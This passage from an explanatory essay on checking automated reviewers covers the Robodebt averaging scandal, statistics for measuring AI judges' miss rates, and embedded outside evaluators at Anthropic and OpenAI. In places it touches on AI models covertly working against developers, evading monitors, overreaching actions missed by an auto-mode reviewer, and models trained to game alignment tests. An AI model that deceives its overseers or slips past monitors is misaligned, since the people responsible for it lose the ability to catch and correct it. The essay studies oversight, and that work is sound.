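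In an invented example of the mistake, a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The system averages her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives an income of $1,000 a fortnight. It therefore reduces her benefit by $450 for each fortnight she claimed and bills her $5,850 that she does not owe.

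Before the scheme, staff usually investigated such differences and could obtain payslips from employers. The government removed most of that work, which let the agency pursue far more cases but left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Later versions brought staff back into parts of the process, but averaging continued until late 2019. This supports Green's concern, because a person who carefully applies an unlawful method still gets an unlawful result.

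Appeals did not stop the scheme either. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals set aside debts because average income could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The agency did not challenge those rulings in court, but it kept averaging other people's incomes and sending them demands.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

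A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, investigated who was responsible for Robodebt. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers had told the inquiry that their sons took their own lives after receiving debt demands.

Holmes traced the failure to choices people made before the system sent its first letter. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would probably require a change in the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not disclose this. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. She also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who ran the welfare agency's department, for failing to correct the misleading proposal.

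In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It had no power to punish those who had already left.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to senior managers in 2017 to warn that the scheme was producing false debts. She understood the system well enough to see its errors but had no authority to stop it.

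## How an AI reviewer can itself be checked

Colleen Taylor could recognise Robodebt's false debts because she understood the scheme's arithmetic. Nobody can follow a language model's verdicts in that way, so a company that doubts its AI reviewer may add a second one to check the first. It then needs a reason to trust the second, and adding a third would raise the same problem. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) calls such sequences "infinite monitoring chains" and considers them inevitable when people neither know the right answers nor want to trust the experts who supply them.

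Comparing AI reviewers with one another can reveal some errors. If two LLM judges give opposite verdicts on the same answer, at least one is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this fact to build an alarm that works without an answer key. From two graders' verdicts on 25 comparisons, he showed that they could not both have been right more than half the time on every type of case. However, the alarm cannot identify the bad grader, and it does not go off when both make the same mistake, as LLM judges often do.

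The chain of checks therefore has to end in something other than another verdict of the same kind, such as test items with known answers, people who redo a random sample of the reviews, a checker simple enough for people to verify, or outsiders who investigate the reviewer.

### Planting errors with known answers

A company can measure an AI reviewer's miss rate directly by planting errors, like the software flaws in DARPA's contest and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and can repeat the test after every update to the model. The main drawback is the expert time it takes, because someone has to invent realistic errors, keep them secret and replace them when they leak.

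Poor items can make a test's results worthless. Ghanem cites a code model that scored 68% on a widely used vulnerability-detection test. Its score fell to about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples.

Even good planted errors may differ from the ones that occur in practice. A coding model tends to produce certain kinds of flaw, and a similar model may tend to overlook them. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

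ratio = miss rate on the coding model's own flaws / miss rate on independently planted flaws

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer misses planted flaws and the coding model's own flaws at the same rate. A hypothetical reviewer that misses 10% of planted flaws and 30% of the coding model's own flaws has a ratio of 3. A company that tested it only on planted flaws would expect a third of the misses it gets. But calculating the ratio requires first finding the coding model's own flaws another way, such as by running the code or waiting for it to fail.

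### What a small test can prove

In March, auto mode missed 9 of 52 real overreaching actions (17%). The reviewer's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval). Four times as many cases with the same share of misses would narrow that range to about 13% to 23%.

A test with no misses also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is p, the probability of catching n bad items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. A reviewer that caught all 52 actions could still have a miss rate of nearly 6%. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 bad items and no misses.

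These calculations assume that the test items are a random sample of the bad items the reviewer will be given. If the test errors are unrealistic, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise, but it still doesn't measure how well the reviewer handles real errors.

### Having people redo a random sample

In random re-review, people take a random sample of the AI reviewer's cases and decide each one again without seeing the AI's verdict. Because the cases are real, nobody has to guess what a realistic error looks like. The sample has to include items the reviewer passed, and it has to be large when misses are rare, as with Meta's product reviews.

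The people who check an AI reviewer may be wrong too. Corrada-Emmanuel cites a figure of about 80% for agreement between human graders in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs. If people disagree on one case in five, having one person recheck each case is a poor way to find out whether an AI reviewer errs in 3% of cases or 6%. Having several people judge each case would help, but it multiplies the work.

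An arrangement that takes less human work is to let the AI reviewer judge many items, have people judge a few of them, and use the human labels to correct the AI's totals.

### Correcting a flawed reviewer's count

Suppose a platform wants to know what share of its posts break a rule. Its AI reviewer has flagged 11% of them, but some of those posts are acceptable and some bad posts got through. The standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

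true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The true rate is the share of posts that really break the rule. Sensitivity is the share of bad items that the reviewer flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of acceptable items that it leaves alone, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The formula comes from counting the flags, each of which falls on either a bad item or an acceptable one:

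flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction. If the human sample shows a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.80, or 7.5%. The raw flag rate of 11% is nearly 50% higher than that.

Now suppose rule-breakers learn to disguise their posts, so that sensitivity drops to 45% while the true rate stays at 7.5%. The reviewer then flags only 8% of posts. If the platform still assumes a sensitivity of 85%, the formula gives 0.03 / 0.80, or 3.75%. The platform would report that violations had halved when its reviewer had become worse at finding them. It could detect this change only by having people label new posts.

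When bad items are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can also make the corrected estimate badly wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous, auto mode would block about 0.57% of the commands, and the formula would estimate that roughly 0.2% are dangerous, which is correct. If the false-alarm rate were assumed to be 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the estimate would fall below 0.1%.

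Shen, Balashankar and colleagues point out in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) that the correction becomes unreliable when people have labelled only a few items, because any error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity carries over into the result. Their method estimates all three rates together and keeps sensitivity and specificity within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but makes the result vary less. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all items alike. A version that estimates the rates separately for cases where the judge is more and less confident reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

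### Why a weak judge saves so few human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if an LLM judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a new model answers 10 of 100 questions wrongly. A judge that is no better will be wrong about at least 10 of the 100 answers. At best, it catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes, and a person must work out which ones.

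If an AI judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the share of human labels it saves is the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Here the square is 0.44, so a company that would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 560. In experiments by Dorner et al., the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The result matters most for the newest models, because a developer may have no better model to use as the judge. It matters less where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a judge that can run a program to see whether it works may be far more accurate than the model that wrote the program, in which case the limit does not apply.

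### When a small program can do the checking

Mathematicians can end the chain in a better way, by writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes an example in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean, a language for such proofs. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple true-or-false conditions can all hold at once, grows exponentially.

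Lean breaks a proof into very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the steps before it by a fixed rule. Bias or carelessness in the AI system that found the proof doesn't affect this check, because the kernel accepts only valid steps. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and anyone who still distrusts it can run the proof through a checker that someone else wrote.

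People still have to confirm that the statement Lean verified is the one they care about. For the refutation, they would check that the Lean version correctly defines 3-SAT and measures running time, and that it adds no assumption that makes the proof easier. This requires reading the definitions and the final statement instead of the whole argument. But before Lean can check the argument, a person or an AI system must write out every step in full.

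Programmers can prove in the same way that software is free of particular kinds of fault, but only those that somebody has specified. Ghanem notes that checking the code cannot reveal a mistake in the specification itself, because the code matches the specification.

Most legal and safety judgments have no specification precise enough to check against. There is no formal test for whether a contractor acted reasonably or a witness is telling the truth, and whether a model is safe depends on situations that nobody has listed. Parts of a judgment can still be checked. A simple program could have found that the reference numbers in Jeanniot's award led to unrelated cases, and another could have detected the double deduction of $4,000 in the invented arbitration over an unpaid invoice. Neither program would have detected that the contractor's earlier payments changed the legal position.

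### Evaluators who work inside the company

Where no simple checker exists, a company can let outsiders investigate. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Much also depends on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs, and outsiders can examine those controls only from inside the company.

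In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

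OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during its largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
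- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Some of this work checks AI reviewers directly, since a monitor may be an AI system that reads another model's output. METR and OpenAI have reached a preliminary agreement on a separate test of a monitor.

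Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe terms that differ from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas, for four months | Selected models, tests and records, for six weeks |
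| Publication | Its own reports, with no company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, without results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo Research | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve its staff |

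All three evaluators may tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

### How independent are they?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,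 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

Conversations with employees matter because they can reveal problems that an outsider would not think to look for. Apollo Research may publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of a remark that is true but embarrassing. Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

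The restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. If serious risks can arise before a model's release, the public has a strong interest in results about internal models, which Transluce is not allowed to publish. The board committee will see those results, but it belongs to the foundation behind the company being assessed.

METR's wider access at Anthropic has not given the public much more evidence. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check much of the reasoning, so they have to rely on METR's reputation.

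In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, but found Anthropic's own case for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no", flaws that an evaluator who looked only at the conclusion would have missed.

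Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

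*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that the company's tests are weak, because outsiders would want to know this while the company is still relying on those tests.

Better terms would not solve a deeper problem raised in Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator in this position has plenty of access but no ground truth. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers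 can develop standards without relying on judgments they cannot inspect, and heavy redaction makes that harder.

Embedded evaluators would be better suited to a narrower question, such as how many dangerous commands auto mode lets through. They could plant their own errors and have people recheck a random sample of its approvals to get a miss rate that did not come from the seller.

### Public auditors and the fight over licences

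A company that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic and other AI companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators. That wording does not stop them from choosing who evaluates them.

A public audit body could assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. It could also test every company's AI reviewer on the same secret set of planted errors, which would make the reviewers' miss rates comparable for the first time. The body would have to compete with those companies for experts, and its set of errors would be tempting to steal.

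Public oversight will matter even more if courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools, as Caputo proposes. He expects this would lead courts to examine whether a system works, rather than merely confirm that a paper trail exists. But if an agency may audit itself, it can gain the court's deference by passing a test that it designed and marked. An outside auditor would make this much safer.

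The United States has not settled who may do this work. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the draft, which would have overridden some state laws.

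A regulator that licensed evaluators could turn away firms that lack expertise or have a financial stake in the result, and could withdraw the licence of an evaluator that kept missing serious problems. The EU similarly requires national regulators to certify the outside bodies that hear users' disputes with online platforms. However, Cotra's point implies that a regulator cannot easily examine people on methods that do not exist yet. Strict entry rules could also leave the work to a few large firms, although smaller groups such as METR and Apollo Research have done much of it so far.

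A modest licence could avoid most of these difficulties. The regulator could require evaluators to disclose their funding. It could also test evaluators the way they test AI reviewers, by giving them a system with known faults and counting how many they find. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, and this test would measure the expertise.

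Licensing evaluators would still not make their findings binding. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator who found that a company's AI reviewer missed a third of dangerous actions could publish the figure, but the company would probably decide whether to act on it.
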